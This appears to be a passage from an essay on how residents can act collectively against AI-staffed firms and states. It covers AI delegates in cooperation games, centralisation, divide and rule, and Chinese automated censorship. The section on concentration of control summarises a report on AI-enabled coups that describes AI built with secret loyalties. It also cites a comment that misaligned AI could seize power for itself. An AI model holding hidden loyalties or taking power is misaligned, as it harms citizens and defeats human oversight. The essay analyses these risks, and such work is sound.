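*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a six-player game. Each player had 40 units, and the group had ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool, or 20 each if split equally. If the group fell short, all the players risked losing whatever they had kept. The group did best by reaching the target when the risk of loss was above 50 per cent, but at zero risk every unit given was wasted.

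Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five still gave when there was no risk. Several correctly worked out which choice would earn more but hardly changed what they gave. No model stopped giving altogether when the other five players were programs that always gave nothing, which put the target out of reach.

Differences in instructions probably explain much of the gap between these results and CoopEval's. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points. Huynh and colleagues' standard instructions didn't give the player a goal, but said that the group "must" reach its target. When Huynh and colleagues instead told each model that only its own cash payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk, as a competent delegate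 for a selfish owner would. The games also differ, because in Huynh and colleagues' game, giving an equal share can be in a player's own interest when the risk is high.

A generous default may not last once owners compare results. Within a single group in this game, whoever gives less ends up with more on average, unless missing the target means certain loss. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population whose members copy the most successful among them. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured the model that gave least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share when the risk of loss was moderate or high. Residents who compare their delegates only with their neighbours' might therefore choose the ones that give least, even though the whole town would do better with delegates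 that give their fair share.

### Binding a delegate

A common agent could bind the residents' delegates as it did the models in CoopEval. On the street, it would announce that it will contribute everyone's $20 if all ten residents hand over their decisions, and nothing otherwise. A resident who hands over his decision can expect to end with $60 if his neighbours do too. If he stays out, the agent contributes nothing and he ends with $20, so he should join.

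This is the ten-signature contract in another form, and one holdout can still ruin it. If nine residents have joined, each would end with $54 by going ahead without the tenth, but only $20 if the agent carries out its threat. They would want to change the plan, and a holdout who foresees this would expect to end with $74. The arrangement works only if the residents have given up the power to rewrite the agent's instructions or set up a second agent for nine. If they have, software can stick to a plan more reliably than a committee of neighbours can.

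Giving up that power in advance may also help people. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar game in which groups that delegated to artificial agents reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves, possibly because people who must fix a rule beforehand can't decide halfway through to stop contributing when someone else gives too little.

Money is the easiest contribution to guarantee, because a delegate's owner can put it in escrow before the delegate starts to bargain. A delegate can also promise that its owner will join a protest at a plant's gate at six o'clock on Saturday, but the owner has to go in person, might be arrested, and can still decide that day not to go.

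## What changes when the opponent is a unified, AI-staffed state or firm

For now, a government can arrest protesters only if police officers are willing to do it, and their commanders can't always count on that. If AI systems did the officers' work, the government would need to win over fewer people. A firm that replaced its staff with AI would be in a similar position.

### Why AI may concentrate control

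The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. The same is true inside a firm, where a café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes and headquarters doesn't. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this reason for leaving decisions to local managers, because it turns much of what they know into data and lets headquarters process far more data than any group of executives could.

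Their model compares a firm whose headquarters owns the branches with one whose managers own them. Managers invest more in branches they own, because they have something to fall back on if they quarrel with headquarters. Headquarters can make the branches worth more by coordinating them, but only as many as it can keep track of. With N identical branches, of which headquarters can track K, central ownership is certain to be better when:

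λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

When headquarters coordinates a branch with others, an investment in that branch yields λ times as much. Without headquarters, a manager could get a share α of the uncoordinated yield. With ten branches and α equal to one half, coordination has to multiply the yield by about eight if headquarters can track only two branches, but by only 1.6 if AI lets it track all ten.

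Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They point out that Mrs. Fields Cookies already used software in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Most of that growth came before current AI, so it may reflect the effects of earlier information technology and supports the forecast only indirectly.

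A firm can centralise its decisions and still depend on thousands of people to carry them out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider what would happen if a ruler no longer had that dependence. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and a coup could fail because too many refused. The report describes three ways AI could remove this check:

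- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else believes to be neutral.
- A small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

### Rivals, suppliers and unreliable machines

No existing state or large firm is fully unified. Governments contain factions, and King, Pan and Roberts (2013) acknowledge in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that even the Chinese government has agencies and levels that work at cross purposes. If each faction controlled its own AI systems, residents might find an ally among the factions.

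But a few factions can bargain with each other much more easily than 10,000 residents can. The economist Randall Holcombe uses the Coase theorem to define a political elite as the people who face low transaction costs when they negotiate over policy. Elites can reach deals that suit all of them, often at the expense of everyone else.

Suppliers are another check, because a government that buys its AI from a private developer also gets the rules the developer trained into it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) treats this as a danger because it moves authority from elected officials to companies. Residents facing an abusive government might welcome it, since the government's software could refuse an order. But a determined state can develop its own models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025)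 reports that the Chinese government is backing models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor what people say in them, a market too small to interest most commercial developers.

The AI systems may also fail or pursue their own aims. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a coup leader would have to trust his AI systems while they seized power, because he couldn't easily use people to control them. That would make it easier for misaligned systems (ones that don't share his aims) to take power for themselves. The leader should worry about this, but it doesn't help the residents, who would then face a unified opponent with no human in charge.

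### Changing what people gain and lose

In the examples so far, the firm has mostly waited while the residents decided whether to pay. It could instead change what each of them gains by paying.

A resident might pay into the fund because his guilt at letting his neighbours down outweighs, by $6, what he would gain by withholding. If the firm gave a $7 gift card to every household that stayed out of the fund, he would withhold. A threat could also make him withhold if he thought the firm was likely enough to find out that he had paid. A $70 penalty with a one-in-twenty chance of detection costs him $3.50 on average, so he still pays. If better surveillance raises the chance to one in two, the same penalty costs him $35 on average, so he withholds.

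An opponent can deter a whole group even when it has the means to punish only one person. Suppose the lawsuit needs six contributors, and the firm can afford to do $100 of harm to one resident. It announces that it will punish whichever contributor comes first in alphabetical order. Ana is first on the list, so she won't contribute. Ben, who is next, realizes that he would then be the first contributor, so he won't contribute either. The same reasoning applies to everyone down to the tenth resident, so nobody contributes.

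Residents could counter this threat with a contract to share any penalty. If six of them sign, each risks only $16.67, which is less than the $40 each gains from the suit. But sharing doesn't help if the firm can do $100 of harm to every contributor, because each of the six would lose $60 overall.

### Divide and rule

A ruler can also make different offers to different groups. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled how a ruler stays in power this way even when all his subjects would be better off without him.

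In a hypothetical state, three groups each produce $100 a year, and the ruler takes $60 from each. Any two groups acting together can remove him. If group A proposes this, the ruler takes everything A has, stops taxing B and C for the year, and pays each of them $5 to refuse. Everyone believes he will honor this offer for the year.

| What happens | Group A | Group B | Group C | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
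| Nobody proposes anything | $40 | $40 | $40 | $180 |
| A proposes and another group joins | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| A proposes and the ruler buys off B and C | $0 | $105 | $105 | $90 |

B and C each prefer $105 to $100, so they refuse to join. A foresees this and stays silent, because proposing would leave it with nothing. B and C have the same reason not to propose, so the ruler collects his $180 every year without paying any bribes. This happens even though all three groups agree that he should go, and each might be well organised internally.

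The offer works less well on people who think ahead. Suppose B and C care as much about next year as about this one. The most the ruler can give them is the $100 he takes from A, or $50 each. If they refuse to join, each gets $150 this year and $40 next year, for a total of $190. If they remove him, each gets $200. But if he also has $40 a year from oil, he can raise each person's total for refusing to $210 and survive. Acemoglu and his colleagues likewise found that this kind of rule is more likely when opponents are short-sighted and when the ruler has money from natural resources or foreign aid.

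Income from AI could play the same role as oil income, because a government that owned profitable machines could fund bribes without taxing the people it bribed. AI could also help the government estimate the lowest offer each group would accept.

The groups might defend themselves by agreeing in advance to divide any bribe equally. B and C would then have to hand over a third of their $210, leaving each group with $70, so they would rather remove the ruler and keep $100 each. To win them over, he would have to leave all three groups with more than $100 each, which is more than they produce. But someone has to enforce the agreement against B and C, and the ruler appoints this country's judges.

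### What censors try to stop

If common knowledge helps people to act, a government that fears collective action should worry more about people organising than complaining. King and colleagues tested this in the first half of 2011 by downloading posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors had read them, then checking repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

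For each burst of discussion, King and colleagues compared the share of posts that censors removed during the burst with the usual share on the same topic. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the burst concerned collective action, such as a protest, but didn't rise for government policies or other news. They also found that censors removed about 80 per cent of posts on collective-action events, whether the writer criticised or supported the state, compared with about 10 per cent on other topics.

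The result suggests that the Chinese government saw coordination as a serious threat, but it can't show that the posts would have led to protests. Other researchers read the evidence on Chinese censorship differently. *Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on media censorship in China, cites work concluding that the Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy.

In 2011, Chinese censors read posts by hand. A single website might employ up to 1,000 of them, and an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people worked as internet police and monitors. AI now does much of this work and can delete banned material within seconds, according to Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies that must follow the same rules. The researchers found from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that people still supply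 the cultural and political judgement the software lacks, but they expect this dependence to shrink.

They also describe AI in policing, courts and prisons, where the government wants software to recommend judgments and sentences as well as draft paperwork. Yeung reports in *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* that the uses include predicting public demonstrations. The introduction to *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an Inter Press Service interview with Fergus Ryan, adds that China is exporting such tools.

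All of this comes from the same ASPI research, which the Human Rights Foundation funded. Much of it rests on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. These are good evidence of what officials want to buy but weaker evidence of how well it works, since a police force can buy software to predict protests that turns out to be inaccurate.

Automated censorship may also have weakened the pattern that King and colleagues found. A government with a limited number of human readers has to choose what to remove, and organising is a sensible priority. If software can read everything, the government can remove criticism too. Chinese rules for generative AI already forbid output that harms "the national image", which covers much more than calls to protest.

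### Bargains that nobody can enforce

If a bad ruler costs his people more than he gains, he and his people should be able to strike a deal. Suppose that without his arbitrary taxes, each of the three groups would invest more and produce $150. The ruler could promise to take no more than $65 from each. He would then receive $195 instead of $180, and each group would keep $85 instead of $40.

A "political Coase theorem" would predict that they make this deal. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu explains why they often don't. Courts can enforce private bargains, but no outside body can enforce a bargain with whoever controls the courts. Once the groups have invested, the ruler can take $110 from each and leave it with the same $40 as before. The groups expect this, so they don't invest. They also can't pay him to leave, because once he has given up the army, they have no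 reason to keep paying.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when one side had more ways to commit than the other, and when using them meant transferring political power. However, researchers enforce commitments in a laboratory, while nobody enforces a ruler's promises.

A ruler's promises are harder to believe when the balance of power is changing quickly. People who can shut down the economy this year might win a promise of lower taxes, but if AI does their jobs next year, the ruler no longer has to fear them and can break the promise. A worthwhile concession would have to give them lasting power. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argue that elites extended voting rights because a promise to share wealth would not have outlasted the unrest.

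### Strikes when few people do the work

A strike works because an employer needs the people who walk out. The political theorist Gene Sharp argued in 1973 that rulers likewise have power only as long as enough people cooperate with them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that AI could weaken this leverage in several parts of society at once by taking over people's labour, thinking and participation. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose rulers live off oil and neglect their citizens.

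Workers may not lose leverage gradually as AI replaces them. Suppose a plant with 100 workers loses $50,000 for every day it is shut, and the firm could settle a strike by giving each worker a raise of $200 a day, or $20,000 a day in total. If AI replaces 95 of the workers but the plant still can't run without the other five, a strike by those five costs the firm just as much. Five people are also much easier to organise than a hundred. However, the firm can settle with them for only $1,000 a day, and they may not care whether their neighbours have clean air. Once AI replaces the last five, a strike is no longer possible.

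The last workers may well be the ones who repair things, because people still have an advantage in dexterity and handling rare situations, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think. An AI-staffed firm also depends on electricity, chips and transport from other firms, whose workers may still be able to strike. Residents can boycott its products too, but a boycott has its own free-rider problem and doesn't work against a plant that sells only to other companies. A government funded by AI would have less reason to fear a tax strike.

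Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present an argument about where AI could lead, but they don't measure how much leverage workers have lost. If they are right, residents would do better to secure votes, legal rights and control over permits while they can still strike than to rely on striking later.

### Who runs the platform and who enforces the contract

A firm that has to obey the law is a much easier opponent than a state that controls the law, even if AI does all the work in both. The firm can't arrest the residents or close their bank accounts, and a court can order it to stop the fumes. The residents can also ask the government to regulate the plant or to pay for air tests out of taxes, so they don't have to overcome free-riding entirely by themselves. This advantage shrinks if the firm can shape the law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated industries have more capacity to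 lobby, and that firms whose AI decides what people read have another source of political power.

**Consensus tools.** Residents who oppose a firm can choose who runs their platform, but they can't always keep the firm's fake accounts off it. In the earlier Polis example, the proposal for air tests scored 0.81. If the firm created 20 fake accounts that voted together, the software might treat them as a third opinion group. If it did, their unanimous opposition would cut the score to about 0.04, because the formula gives small groups so much weight. Verifying identities would prevent this, but it would also create a record of who took part.

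Even an honest result can help the firm. The opinion map would show the firm that the smaller group strongly opposed closing the plant but supported air tests and filters. The firm could then satisfy that group cheaply by offering only the tests, leaving the others to demand filters without that group's support.

A state can decide which tools exist. Chinese regulators must approve AI models before the public can use them, and the rules forbid output that incites "subversion of state power". An AI mediator that drafted a call to protest would probably break those rules. The government might still welcome a tool that collected complaints and sent them only to officials, who would learn what people wanted without letting citizens see each other's views. King and colleagues cite research suggesting that authoritarian governments sometimes tolerate small protests to learn which communities are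 discontented.

An organiser collecting conditional commitments needs to know who has pledged, but the same list would help anyone who wants to punish those people. Keeping the names sealed until the pledges reach their target offers some protection. A state that sees names as they arrive can arrest the first three people, but it would find it much harder to act against 5,000 at once. Residents could still see a running total, but they would have to trust it, and pledges to attend a protest are easy to fake. An infiltrator could add 50 invented names to help the total reach its target, and a real resident might then turn up alone.

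Holding money in escrow prevents fake pledges but relies on a bank and a court. Residents opposing a firm can use both, and a judge could enforce the payments and an agreement to share any penalties or bribes. A state that controls the law could freeze the account, declare the contract illegal and use the list of depositors as evidence. Software that pays out automatically might remove the need for a judge, but it can't get an imprisoned resident released.

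Loyal AI delegates could help residents resist divide-and-rule by reporting private offers to one another and holding residents to an agreement to refuse them. But if all 10,000 residents use delegates from one provider, whoever controls the provider could change every delegate's advice at once, or use the delegates' records to find out which residents most want to fight. The firm could then buy the provider or make a deal with it instead of dealing with residents separately. Residents could reduce this risk by using several providers, and privacy and contract law would give them some protection against a firm. Using several providers helps much less against a state, because one law can require all of them to hand over their records.
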